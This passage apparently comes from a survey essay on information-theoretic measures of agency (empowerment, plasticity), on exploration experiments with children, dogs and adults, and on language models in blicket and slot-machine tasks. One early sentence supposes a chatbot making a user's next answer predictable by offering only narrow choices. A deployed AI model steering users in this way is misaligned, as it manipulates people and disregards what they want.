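where A is the agent's action, S′ is the state that follows, and the maximum runs over all the ways of choosing actions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts this in plain terms: an agent whose actions do nothing has 0 bits, and one that can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits. A player with four movement keys has 2 bits on open floor. In a corner, where two of the keys only bump into walls, the player can reach two new cells or stay put, which makes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Boxed in on all sides, the player has none. Keys that sometimes slip at random also lower the score. The measure rewards reaching places from which many different results are reliably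 available.

That version covers a fixed set of actions and where they lead. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) lets the agent watch the results and respond between moves. The total then cannot exceed the number of moves times log₂ of the number of actions, which is 20 bits for ten moves with four keys. According to the paper, the maximum scores a state and doesn't predict what anyone there will do. Two players with the same keys in the same cell have the same empowerment, even if one plays very badly.

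An agent can have either control or knowledge without the other. Someone who reads a long code through a window knows all of it but has no influence over it. Someone who can set ten light switches has 10 bits of empowerment, but may know nothing about the contents of the locked box beside them. Csaky proves that such cases exist for any number of bits, and that an agent can predict a result perfectly by forcing it, without learning what would otherwise have happened. For example, a chatbot could make a user's next answer predictable by offering only narrow choices, and never find out what the user wanted.

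### Plasticity and its tension with empowerment

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure of influence in the opposite direction to empowerment, from what an agent observes to what it does. An agent and its environment affect each other continually, so the measure has to separate the two directions of influence. Ordinary mutual information can't do this because it is the same in both directions.

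Abel and colleagues build on directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. For two sequences X and Y, it is

I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

At each step i, the formula treats Y's past as known and counts how many further bits X's history supplies about Y's next value. It then adds up the steps. Abel and colleagues generalise this so that the two sequences can cover different stretches of time, which makes it possible to follow an agent's plasticity as it learns. With O for observations and A for actions, the two measures are

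plasticity = I(O → A)
empowerment = I(A → O)

Plasticity and empowerment can each be measured for one agent in one environment or as a potential. Potential plasticity is the maximum plasticity over a set of environments, and potential empowerment is the maximum empowerment over a set of ways of acting. An agent that repeats one action, follows a fixed script or responds only to the time has zero plasticity in every environment.

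In this framework, an agent and an environment are the same kind of object, since each receives and produces symbols, and swapping the labels turns one into the other. An agent's plasticity therefore exactly equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, which is why the paper describes one as the mirror of the other. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob play poker, and each is the other's environment. With more chips, Alice can place more kinds of bet, which raises her empowerment and so lets her play influence Bob's more.

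The two flows also obey a conservation law:

I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A)

All the information that actions and observations share comes from one of the two flows. Over n steps, this shared information cannot exceed n times log₂ of the number of possible actions or of possible observations, whichever is smaller. An agent that reaches this limit can gain plasticity only by giving up empowerment. To illustrate the tension, Abel and colleagues imagine a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on, so the mouse can get new information from the light but cannot control it. At the other end, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing new by seeing it. In the rooms between, the lever works some of the time.

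This tension is a proved limit, but it applies only when both quantities are measured over the same stretch of time. An agent can explore first and exploit what it found later. An agent well below the limit can also increase both quantities at once. Csaky adds that if everything between agent and world passes through a channel that carries at most b bits, the sum of plasticity and empowerment cannot exceed b.

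### Are two positive numbers enough for agency?

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. They leave a full conceptual analysis to later work.

Suppose a machine receives a random bit at each step and outputs a copy of it at the next. Its plasticity is 1 bit per step, the maximum for a machine with two possible outputs, but it learns nothing because it follows the same rule at every step. The machine has no effect on the bits it receives, so its empowerment is zero and the conjecture sensibly implies that it is not an agent.

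A small change to the machine makes the conjecture's result much less sensible. Suppose the machine sees its own output on a lamp and copies wrongly one time in ten, at random. Its plasticity falls to 0.53 bits per step. Its empowerment rises from zero to 0.47, because the lamp now shows errors that could not have been predicted from the machine's earlier observations. The sum is still 1 bit, the limit for two possible outputs. Both numbers are now positive, so the machine qualifies as an agent under the conjecture, although it has only become less reliable.

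Without the slips, the lamp would have made no difference. If past observations fix each action, an onlooker learns nothing new from the action, and the formula gives zero empowerment. A chess program that always makes the same move in the same position would therefore not be an agent until a programmer added some randomness. Treating empowerment as a potential avoids this result, but then the number measures the options open to the program more than the program itself. I think the conjecture works better as a necessary condition, with both quantities treated as potentials. A system that could never respond to anything, or never affect anything, is a poor candidate for agency.

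Abel and colleagues also show that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, which affects tests that use games. In a game without chance, the player's earlier moves determine everything on the screen, so the screen gives no information about the next move beyond what those moves give. A player who works out the whole game therefore gets the same plasticity score, zero, as one who learns nothing.

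An evaluator can avoid this problem by drawing the game at random from a set. With eight equally likely games, plasticity becomes the number of bits, at most 3, that the player's moves reveal about which game was drawn. This is closer to what the evaluator wants, because it is above zero only if the player's behaviour depends on the game. However, a player that merely reacted to a coloured label on each game would still get the maximum score. *Artificial Agency Program* warns that high plasticity may reflect mere reactions, and recommends reporting it alongside a measure of updating, such as how much the agent's parameters changed. But for a language model with fixed weights, that change is zero even when the model learns a great deal in context.

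Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, imagine a child with two toys, one that lights up when the child presses a button and one that flickers at random. For an agent with a similar lamp and a noisy screen, the measures give these scores.

| Measure | Lamp that obeys its switch, once the agent knows this | Screen of random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Falls as the visits add up | Stays high if every pattern counts as a new state |
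| Surprise | 0 | Stays high |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0 about the rules |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0, once the agent predicts the odds correctly |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0 |
| Plasticity | 0, because nothing happens by chance | Above 0 if the agent's actions depend on what it sees |

### An agent that maximises plasticity

Researchers have long had methods for training agents to maximise empowerment. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, provide one for plasticity. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as the reward available now plus the discounted value of what follows, so that a computer can find the best behaviour by repeating the calculation. Theirs is

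V(s, a) = max E[ log₂( π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a) ) + γV(s′, a′) ]

After taking action a in state s, the agent reaches state s′ and responds with action a′. The term π is the probability of a′ once the agent has seen s′, and q is its probability beforehand. The logarithm is large when a′ is hard to predict before the agent sees s′ but easy to predict afterwards. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the agent's possible policies. Lucas and Precup prove that repeating the calculation converges on a single set of values, and that at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

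In a test of the method without external reward, the agent reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a maximum of 1, and 0 bits of empowerment in a world with two states and two actions. Empowerment was 0 because the agent's policy was deterministic, and the directed-information formula gives 0 in that case even if the agent's actions have an effect.

In a grid of 35 cells, the agent could cross a bridge into a room that it could navigate freely or into one where every action led to a random cell. It headed for the random room. Maximising plasticity therefore brings back something like the noisy-TV problem, except that the agent reacts to the noise instead of watching it. Lucas and Precup call the work preliminary and see plasticity as something to balance against empowerment and external reward. The method also requires a small world whose transition probabilities the designer knows.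 They note that what their equation maximises differs from the full definition of plasticity.

### Simulated explorers compared

Gruaz and colleagues compared six drives in randomly generated worlds of 100 states, with rooms and corridors. The drives were novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment, one that combines surprise with varied action, and one that favours states that are hard to reach. Some worlds had a sink, a room with 50 extra one-way routes into it. Others had a source, with 50 extra routes out, or a room where actions led to a random neighbour. The agents began without knowing the layout and ran for 2,000 steps in each of 50 worlds of each type. The researchers measured how many states each agent found, how accurately it learned the transitions and how evenly it spread its visits.

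No drive was best on all three measures. In an extended comparison across 135 types of world, information gain was generally best for finding states and learning the transitions, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly, but the layout could reverse the order. Novelty did well when the states formed a single line, but was among the worst for discovery when the paths branched, because novelty seekers missed parallel branches. In worlds with a sink, novelty found states fastest, because agents that tried every unknown action kept falling back into it. A reward that mixed novelty and information gain equally was close to the best on all three measures.

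The researchers then added a prize. When it was there from the start, or when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned its location, agents driven by information gain reached it fastest. When it appeared late and unannounced, novelty seekers did best because they kept returning to every part of the world. An agent that explores well in a short test may therefore be a poor choice for an environment that changes.

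Because of the noise problem, the agents that sought surprise spent much of their time in the random room once they had learned enough about their surroundings. The agents that sought information gain did not, because their reward fell towards zero there as it did everywhere else.

Empowerment did badly throughout. An agent that doesn't yet know what its actions do in a new place expects the same range of possible results from every action, so the place appears to offer no control and the agent stays where it is. Gruaz and colleagues call their version naive empowerment because the agent starts without this knowledge, whereas earlier work usually assumed that it already knew the true effects of its actions. When they gave the agent that knowledge, it spent most of its time in the source room, which offered the most options. The poor results are therefore evidence against using empowerment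 to guide exploration of unfamiliar places, but not against using it to measure control or to help explain how people play.

The researchers let an agent act at random and computed all six rewards at every step. Surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87, even though agents pursuing one ended up in different places from agents pursuing the other. A single record of play may therefore not show which of the two an agent was pursuing. A world with a noisy region gives a much better chance of telling them apart.

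Mantiuk and colleagues added danger by using a grid with lava, which ended the attempt, and ice, on which the agent slipped at random. One agent kept simple counts of what it had seen. Over 10,000 steps and five rounds, it explored most thoroughly when it sought information gain, but it also died often because it kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slide. When it sought empowerment, it stayed in its starting state and never died. Adding the two rewards gave the best ratio of discoveries to deaths. The agent then explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it couldn't control its movements there.

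The researchers also tested an agent called Dreamer, which learns a compressed picture of the world from pixels. Novelty unexpectedly failed because this picture kept shifting slightly as the agent learned, so familiar scenes still counted as new and the agent explored little. Information gain worked well in predictable worlds, but where walls moved at random, the agent focused on the walls and seldom reached the goal. Empowerment worked better in such worlds because the agent had to move around to keep control.

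This seems to contradict the calculation that noise is worth 0 bits, and the exact counting in Gruaz and colleagues' simulations, but the formula is different. To keep the computation manageable, Mantiuk and colleagues scored each new image by how much it changed Dreamer's estimate of the current state, rather than Dreamer's knowledge of the rules. A randomly moving wall changes that estimate every time. A true measure of information about the rules would be unaffected by the noisy screen, but the approximations that large systems need may not be.

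Both studies used small artificial worlds, and Gruaz and colleagues gave their agents perfect memory and efficient planning. The studies' results show the effects of each reward under those conditions, but not which reward, if any, describes a language model.

### Computing the measures for a language model

Expected information gain is the easiest of the six measures to use, provided that the evaluator builds the environment. The evaluator can list the possible rules and their probabilities, calculate how much an ideal reasoner should expect to learn from each probe, and compare the model's choice with the best one available. This requires no access to the model's internals. But it scores the model against the evaluator's list of rules, which may differ from the possibilities the model is considering. A model that had wrongly dismissed four of eight rules might choose a probe that divides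 the other four perfectly but from which the ideal reasoner would learn little. The evaluator would need the model's own probabilities, and evidence that the model acts on them, to distinguish a bad choice of probe from bad beliefs.

Measuring learning progress would require the probabilities that the model assigns to its next observation, which the developer of a closed model may not provide. Since the weights stay fixed during a session, the "old" and "new" models would be the same model given a shorter and a longer record of play. The evaluator would test both on the same later observations.

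Measuring novelty requires a rule for deciding when two observations show the same state. So does measuring empowerment when the observations are text, because one state can be described in many ways. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) address this by converting each observation and action into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They train a network to pick out the observation that actually came later from a set that also includes observations from other runs. If knowing the model's action makes the correct observation easier to pick, the action influenced what followed.

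The researchers checked the method on 800 runs of language models in small grids and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with 81 positions in their version, where they could also calculate the true values directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. Simple counting produced much larger errors once the researchers varied the wording. Their method also has a bias, which may not disappear when the network sees a limited number of wrong answers in training. It measures the influence of the actions the model takes, not the most influence it could have. Because it pools many runs, it measures how much influence the model usually has, but gives little information about how the model came to understand the environment in any one run.

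*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* proposes measuring the share of the total information in an interaction that earlier context and actions have in common with what comes next. It estimates this share from token frequencies in 4,574 turns of conversation between a small language model and three larger ones. The estimates tracked a measure of text similarity in 29 of 34 sets of conversations, but tracked another model's quality ratings in only 15. Token frequencies can miss the meaning of an exchange entirely. For example, a player that discovers that a red key opens a blue door might barely change which words it uses.

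Plasticity is the measure furthest from practical use. Abel and colleagues leave the design of efficient estimators to future work. An evaluator would have to run the model many times from a fresh start, in environments that vary at random, and estimate how each move depends on everything that came before. This is far harder than counting how few moves a player needs, as tests of action efficiency do. With only four keys, there are more than a million possible sequences of ten moves, even ignoring what appears on the screen. The evaluator would therefore have to group the moves and screens into a few categories, and a different grouping could give a different score.

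## Experiments on exploration in children, adults and animals

Psychologists can't restart a child as evaluators can restart a language model. They instead show several groups of children almost the same thing, leave one group with something unexplained, and compare what the groups do next. In these comparisons, children and some animals investigate more where they have something left to learn, which is the main reason to think that we can learn something about an explorer from how it explores.

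### A toy with two levers

In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) showed a red box with two levers to 64 preschoolers, whose average age was four years and nine months. One lever raised a toy duck through the top of the box, and the other raised a puppet made of drinking straws. Both figures came up in the middle, so a child couldn't tell by looking which lever raised which figure.

In one group, the child and the experimenter took a lever each and pressed them together three times, and the duck and the puppet appeared together each time. This could mean that each lever raised one figure, that one lever raised both, or that the levers worked only in combination. Children in the other three groups also saw each lever work separately, which showed what each one did. The experimenter then brought out a new yellow box with a single lever and left each child to play with either box for a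 minute.

Children generally prefer new toys. Those who had seen the levers work separately mostly reached for the new yellow box first, and in two of these three groups they also played with it longer. The children who had seen only joint presses played longer with the familiar red box. A drive for novelty can't explain the difference, because the red box was about equally familiar to all four groups. The design also rules out some other explanations. One comparison group saw each figure as often as the joint-press group did, another had the same number of turns, and in the third the child never got to work the toy alone.

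Of the 16 children who had seen only joint presses, 12 later pressed each lever by itself. If the only possibilities were that the left lever raised the duck and the right one the puppet, or the reverse, pressing one lever would provide 1 bit of information and pressing both would provide none. This result is limited evidence of planning, because children in this group often pressed both levers at once too, and a child playing without a plan for half a minute could easily press each one alone at some point. Schulz and Bonawitz claim only that such play could produce the evidence a child needs. They didn't test whether the children learned how the box worked, and most of the children were visitors to a science museum, where people expect to explore.

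The choice between the boxes is the stronger result, but it doesn't show that children seek as much information as possible, because they could also have learned something from the yellow box.

### After an impossible event

In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) studied 110 infants aged 11 months. In one experiment, 20 infants watched an object roll down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall. When the experimenter removed the screen, half saw that the wall had stopped the object, while the others saw it on the far side, as if it had passed through. Another 20 watched an object slide along a surface. For half, it stayed on the surface, and for the others it went past the edge and hung in the air. Each infant had ten seconds to look at the outcome, then a minute to play with the same object and a new one.

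Infants who had seen a possible event explored both objects about equally, while those who had seen an impossible one preferred the object from the event. They tended to bang an object that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop one that had seemed to float. Each group had only ten infants, and the result for dropping, taken alone, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The contrast between banging and dropping was much clearer, with about a 0.4% probability of arising by chance.

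In other experiments, Stahl and Feigenson taught infants that an object made a particular sound, such as a squeak. The infants learned the sound after seeing the object do something impossible, but showed no sign of learning it after a possible event. They also didn't learn the sound of a different object that the experimenter introduced after an impossible event, so the surprise hadn't simply made them more alert.

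The infants' behaviour may not show that they were testing hypotheses about solidity and gravity. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* offers a simpler explanation for similar behaviour. An unexpected change may make infants act in more varied ways, as it does in rats, and they may then keep the actions that turn out to be informative. But more variety alone would not explain why one group banged the object and the other dropped it. The infants must already have connected dropping with falling, and banging with solidity, though this connection could be a habit from earlier play rather than a hypothesis about the object in front of them.

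A follow-up by Perez and Feigenson (2022) makes the habit explanation less likely. Infants again saw an object seem to pass through a barrier, but some of them then saw the hole it had gone through. These infants explored the object less. They had seen the same surprising event, so surprise alone doesn't account for the extra exploration, which seems to depend on whether the event still needs an explanation. The event doesn't have to be physically impossible. Perez and Feigenson describe a study by Sim and Xu (2017) in which an experimenter drew balls from boxes of many colours, apparently at random. Infants aged 13 months spent more time reaching into a box that had produced balls of only one colour than into one that had produced a mixture.

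Dogs show part of this pattern. In *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events* (Völter, Tomašić and colleagues, 2023), 63 pet dogs watched a ball roll behind two screens with a gap between them. Some dogs saw the ball cross the gap. Others saw it disappear behind the first screen and emerge from behind the second without crossing the gap, because the experimenter had hidden a second ball there. The dogs then had three minutes with the ball and two other toys. Those that had not seen the ball cross the gap spent an average of 43.9 seconds with it, compared with 16.4 seconds for those that had.

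Other measures in the study were less clear. The dogs were no more likely to approach the ball first after the impossible event, and the difference in how they divided their time among the three toys was only marginally significant. They dropped the ball more often, but perhaps only because they spent longer with it. The study shows that a broken expectation can prompt a dog to investigate, but not that dogs choose an action to suit the puzzle, as the infants seemed to. However, it is hard to think of anything a dog could do to the ball to find out why it had failed to appear in the gap.

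### Children, adults and unusual rules

A blicket detector is a box that lights up or plays music when someone puts the right objects on it. Experimenters call these objects blickets, a made-up word, so that the name gives participants no clue about which objects they are. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) compares preschoolers with university students using such a machine.

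Participants first watched the experimenter try a set of objects. For some participants, any single blicket started the machine, while for others it took two blickets together. Everyone then saw ambiguous results with new objects. One object did nothing by itself, but the machine started when the experimenter added a second object, which nobody tried alone. If one blicket is enough, only the second object is a blicket, but if the machine needs two, both are. Children who had seen the two-blicket rule were more likely than adults to apply it to the new objects. The adults tended to return to the more usual assumption that a single object is enough to start the machine.

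*When children are better learners than adults are* (Gopnik, 2017) reports the same pattern among children in Peru and in Head Start, a US preschool programme for low-income families. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better* (Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas, 2015) considers two explanations. Adults may have stronger expectations about how things work because they have more experience, or younger minds may be more flexible and exploratory in general. Lucas left both explanations open when the blicket study came out, according to *Preschoolers can outsmart college students at figuring out gizmos* (Medical Xpress, 2014).

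The experimenter chose every object that went on the machine, so the study tested how people revise their beliefs when someone else supplies the evidence, not how they choose what to test. It is nevertheless often cited as evidence about exploration. The study also counts against a simple version of the idea that inquiry is a sign of agency. Adults run their own lives much more than four-year-olds do, and nobody would call them lesser agents for being slower to accept an odd rule about a machine. Experience gave them an assumption that is usually right. A test built around rules that break such assumptions will penalise people for knowledge that serves them well elsewhere.

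### What people try in open-ended games

In the experiments described so far, psychologists decided what there was to find out. Open-ended games leave more of that decision to the player. In Little Alchemy 2, players start with air, earth, fire and water, and combine two things at a time to make new ones, such as mud from water and earth. The game has 720 things in all, and most combinations produce nothing.

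*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle et al., 2023) analysed the choices of 29,493 players. Players favoured pairs likely to make something new on the next attempt, and also pairs likely to produce things they could use to make many others. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2025) cites this as evidence that people seek empowerment.

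The preference disappeared when Brändle and colleagues removed the recognisable meanings from the game. A player who sees the word "water" can guess that it will combine with many things, but can't guess this from a meaningless label. The players were therefore relying on what they already knew about the world, so the result shows how people explore when their knowledge still applies, but not that they would seek empowerment in a wholly unfamiliar environment.

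Lidayan and colleagues compared people with artificial agents in Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game. The player moves around a grid, gathers materials, makes tools, and has to eat, drink and sleep to stay alive. After a death, the player starts again on a new map. The researchers recruited 51 children and 24 adults, but excluded children under eight from the analysis because the game was too hard for them, which left 26 children. Participants watched a video about the controls and played for up to 20 minutes. The researchers gave them no goal and showed them no score.

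Two of the artificial agents learned from intrinsic rewards, one for crossing from familiar into new territory and the other for reaching a wide variety of states. A third learned from points for staying alive and for unlocking the achievements that the researchers also used to score exploration. Each trained for a million steps. Adults did better than the first two agents on all five measures, which included how much of the map a player saw and how many kinds of achievement the player unlocked. The agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance.

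The study compared people with only one kind of AI system, and the comparison was not very fair. The agents began with no knowledge of the world, whereas 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, so Crafter was already familiar to most of the participants.

Lidayan and colleagues also found that people who visited more varied states, and people with more empowerment, unlocked more achievements. Information gain showed no such relationship. They suggest that a player can score highly on their measure of information gain by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions in Crafter have no effect. The correlation between empowerment and achievements may come partly from overlap between the two scores. The researchers calculated empowerment from the results of each player's own actions, and a player who has made more tools will usually have a longer record of actions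 with distinct effects. Even without this overlap, the correlation wouldn't show what the players were trying to achieve.

In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (2024), Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who worked on the Crafter study, argues that an agent with a more accurate causal model can control more of its surroundings. She also argues that an agent that tries to gain control has to find out which of its actions make a difference, and so improves its causal model. The two-lever toy fits her theory that discovery and control go together, since a child who learns which lever raises the duck has discovered a cause and can now raise the duck at will.

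The theory works less well for causes that nobody can manipulate. People learn that the moon causes the tides without gaining any influence over either, and Csaky proves that it is possible to have knowledge or control without any of the other. The theory must also assume that children seek to increase their control, because agents in Gruaz and colleagues' simulations explored very little when they sought only the control they believed they already had.

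### Can an animal want to know?

Much of the evidence on animals concerns exploration that brings no food or safety. Nagel (2023) gives several examples in *Natural curiosity*. Rats that have gone 24 hours without food explore fresh bedding before eating the food in front of them, and rats will cross an electrified floor to reach a new area. Octopuses handle plastic toys equally often whether or not they are hungry, so they aren't simply mistaking the toys for prey. Rhesus monkeys learned to open a mechanical puzzle with six catches and nothing inside.

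Other monkeys gave up some of their juice to learn the outcome of a gamble early, although the information couldn't help them. They gave up more when the odds were closer to even, when the outcome carries the most information. People behave similarly. Hsee and Ruan (2016) left participants waiting in a room with trick pens they could click to pass the time. Red stickers marked pens that gave a mild electric shock, green stickers marked harmless pens, and yellow stickers marked pens that might do either. In four minutes, people clicked an average of 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green and 1.0 red.

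Philosophers have traditionally described curiosity as a desire to know. But desiring something seems to require some idea of it, and it is doubtful that a rat has any idea of knowledge. So either rats aren't curious or the traditional description isn't quite right.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes the second view. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that an animal searching for information directs a question at its surroundings and doesn't think about its own mind. On their account, a lost bee flies in loops because of a state with the content "where the hive is". Carruthers (2024), in *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity*, still holds that creatures with no conception of minds can be curious, but grants that the traditional view is partly right. As Nagel explains Carruthers's proposal, the brain signals that something is unknown, and the animal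 responds to this signal without needing a theory of what knowledge is.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a later manuscript, also drops the question from its account of curiosity. It argues that curiosity fades by degrees, whereas a simple question is either answered or not. A young rat in a maze gradually loses interest as it learns the layout, even though sniffing the first corner already answered the question of what is nearby. On this theory, a signal of ignorance makes investigative actions such as approaching and sniffing attractive, and learning feels rewarding. Knowledge satisfies curiosity as nutrients satisfy hunger, but the animal need not represent either as its goal.

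Nagel agrees that curious animals need no concept of knowledge, but argues that curiosity still aims at knowledge. She compares curiosity with thirst. Neurons in the forebrain detect the concentration of ions, but the purpose of thirst is to keep the whole body hydrated. In the same way, the brain detects surprise, but the purpose of seeking surprise is to gain knowledge. She objects that if any belief could satisfy curiosity, as some of Carruthers's formulations imply, a false answer would do as well as a true one, and it would be hard to see why evolution favoured the trait. She also doubts that curiosity is always a reaction to something unrecognised. Curiosity about a sealed envelope on a hall table keeps growing over three days, even though the envelope looks the same.

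Her account depends on what counts as surprise. She says that television static is unsurprising because a viewer has no particular expectation about the next pattern. But static scores very high on the mathematical measure of surprise, so she means something closer to a broken expectation. She acknowledges that the noisy-TV problem can trap artificial agents, and suggests that animals may avoid it partly because they can seldom produce random events easily.

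If an animal can be curious without thinking about its own knowledge, a test of curiosity doesn't have to require such thinking. The preschoolers chose the ambiguous toy although earlier studies had found that children, and even untrained adults, are poor at designing controlled experiments. A system's reports of uncertainty and its choices about what to investigate are therefore separate evidence, and failure on one doesn't imply failure on the other.

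Nagel also argues that curiosity isn't essential to agency. The chess program AlphaZero was rewarded only for the results of its games, yet it learned a great deal about chess because every game soon ended and gave it feedback. Curiosity helps where such feedback is rare. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, random play reaches the first reward about once in 500,000 attempts. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also had no curiosity, scored nothing after a million rounds of training, whereas an average person scores about 4,700 points. Exploration therefore indicates how well an agent is suited to a world where rewards are rare, and an agent that doesn't explore may simply never have needed to.

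### From people to machines

Ying and colleagues base their case for testing machines with new games partly on this research, particularly the idea of the child as a scientist who acts to choose between hypotheses. They add that such actions may produce informative results "intentionally or not". That qualification is reasonable for a study of learning, but it leaves unclear how much the same behaviour would show about a machine's agency.

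A good sign of agency should be common among agents and rare among other things. The experiments support only the claim that exploration is common among agents, because psychologists studied children, adults and animals that most people already regard as agents, with no group of non-agents for comparison. Even among these agents, some did not explore. Nagel describes a study by Glickman and Sroges (1966), who put blocks, chains and other objects into the cages of more than 200 species of zoo animal. One hedgehog chewed the objects and carried them around, while another only bristled. A porcupine ignored everything in the first session, then grasped and chewed all of it in the next while dancing on its hind legs. The porcupine was just as much an agent in the first session, so an evaluator should be slow to draw conclusions from one session in which a machine fails to explore.

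Children also have bodies that can get hurt, needs that compete for their time, and the ability to decide for themselves what to do next, all of which may matter more to agency than exploration does. In the Crafter study, about 21% of what children said to themselves expressed a goal, such as "I need to mine some stuff", compared with 10% for adults. Children who talked about goals more often also unlocked more achievements. This suggests that exploring and setting goals are closely connected in children, but the evidence is preliminary because it comes from ten children and nobody has yet repeated the analysis with a larger group.

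In the same study, the artificial agent that earned points for achievements unlocked about as many per attempt, on average, as adults did. However, the researchers had written the list of achievements into its reward, whereas the adults had to decide for themselves that tools were worth making. Readers can't detect this difference from the scores alone.

A behavioural test shouldn't depend on whether evolution, a teacher or a programmer produced the behaviour, but a system's present mechanism is relevant because it affects what the system will do when circumstances change.

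Suppose two machines play with the red box after seeing only joint presses. One presses each lever alone because it hasn't worked out what each does, while the other follows a rule to press every lever once. Both will test the levers separately and look like good experimenters. If they instead see each lever working separately before they play, the first machine has no reason to test the levers again and can turn to the yellow box, while the second will still press them all. The experimenter can see this difference without knowing how either machine came about or looking inside it. The hole in the wall offers the same kind of check. An evaluator could show a system a strange result, explain it to some copies and not to others, and see whether the explanation reduces how much they investigate, a comparison that a single score from an unexplained game doesn't provide.

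These studies also differ from most tests of machines in that they measured the propensity to explore, whereas an unexplained game measures the capability. Nobody asked the rats to inspect their bedding or the octopuses to handle the toys, and the preschoolers heard only that they could go ahead and play. In some of the studies, the animal explored even though doing so meant pain or a delayed meal. To look for the hungry rat's behavior in a machine, an evaluator would have to give the machine a task that it could finish without investigating anything, put something unexplained nearby, attach a penalty to looking at it, and see whether the machine looked.

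## Short laboratory tasks in which language models choose what to test

In most laboratory studies of language models, researchers tell the model to find something out and record which tests it chooses, rather than waiting to see whether it investigates on its own. Many of the tasks come from psychology. They are small enough that a researcher can calculate the best possible strategy and compare it with the model's choices move by move.

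Suppose a blicket machine comes with four objects, any of which may be blickets. The machine may light up when at least one blicket is on it (an "any" rule) or only when all the blickets are on it together (an "all" rule). Leaving aside the case with no blickets, there are 15 possible sets of blickets and two rules, which makes 30 possibilities. If a player first tests one object alone, the machine lights up in 9 of the 30, and the expected information gain is 0.88 bits. If the player first tests two objects together, it lights up in 15 of the 30, and the expected gain is 1 bit, so starting with two objects is slightly better. A researcher can repeat this calculation after every test.

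### Slot machines

In a slot-machine task, or multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses among options that give rewards at different, unknown rates, and sees the result only for the option it chose. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on such a task. In the main version, one of five buttons gave a point 60% of the time, and the others each gave a point 40% of the time. Most runs lasted 100 presses.

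A version with two buttons shows what can go wrong. Button A pays 40% of the time and button B pays 60%, but the player doesn't know this. It presses each once, and by bad luck A pays and B does not, which happens in 16% of games. It then presses A twice more and gets nothing. Before the fifth press, the record is:

- A: 3 presses, 1 point, average 0.33
- B: 1 press, 0 points, average 0

A greedy player chooses the button with the best average so far, so it presses A on this turn and every later one. A's average can fall but never reach zero, because A has paid once, and B's average stays at zero unless the player presses B. The player therefore never learns that B is better.

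A standard remedy, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, adds a bonus for buttons the player has seldom tried. In a common version the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. This rule would have chosen the same first four presses as the greedy rule. On the fifth, A scores 0.33 + 0.96 = 1.29 and B scores 0 + 1.67 = 1.67, so the player tries B again.

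In 48% of simulated runs with five buttons, the greedy rule never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. The figure for UCB was 2%. The same happened in five of ten runs with GPT-4 given the plainest prompt. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the game to 500 presses, GPT-4 abandoned the best button in more than 60% of runs.

The study tried 32 prompt designs, though not all of them with GPT-4, and only one combination of model and prompt explored well. That combination was GPT-4 with a hint to balance exploring and exploiting, an up-to-date table of each button's presses and average, and an instruction to reason step by step. In longer runs, GPT-4 abandoned the best button 12% of the time when it received the raw list of results instead of the table, compared with 3% with the table. With two other prompts, GPT-4 failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons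 about equally often and never settling on one.

Over 100 presses, GPT-4 earned a higher median reward with the plainest prompt than with the one that made it explore, because some runs happened to find the best button early and kept pressing it. The rewards alone therefore hid the failure to explore, which became visible only when the researchers counted how often the model stopped trying the best button.

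Later models do better, at least when the payoffs stay fixed. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with and without "thinking", meaning reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The study used a statistical model to separate random exploration, meaning inconsistency in a player's choices, from directed exploration, which favours options the player knows less about. With two options and fixed average payoffs, the thinking models showed about as much of each as 45 human players did. In a 300-round game with four options, the average payoffs drifted, so players had to keep checking whether a previously poor option had become the best. The models fell short of people in directed exploration in this game, although in some conditions they lost about as much reward as people did.

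A model's score on a slot-machine task also combines its ability to gather evidence with its ability to use it. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested the two abilities separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*. They found that reasoning models were the most promising for exploiting what was already known, but were often too slow or expensive for practical use.

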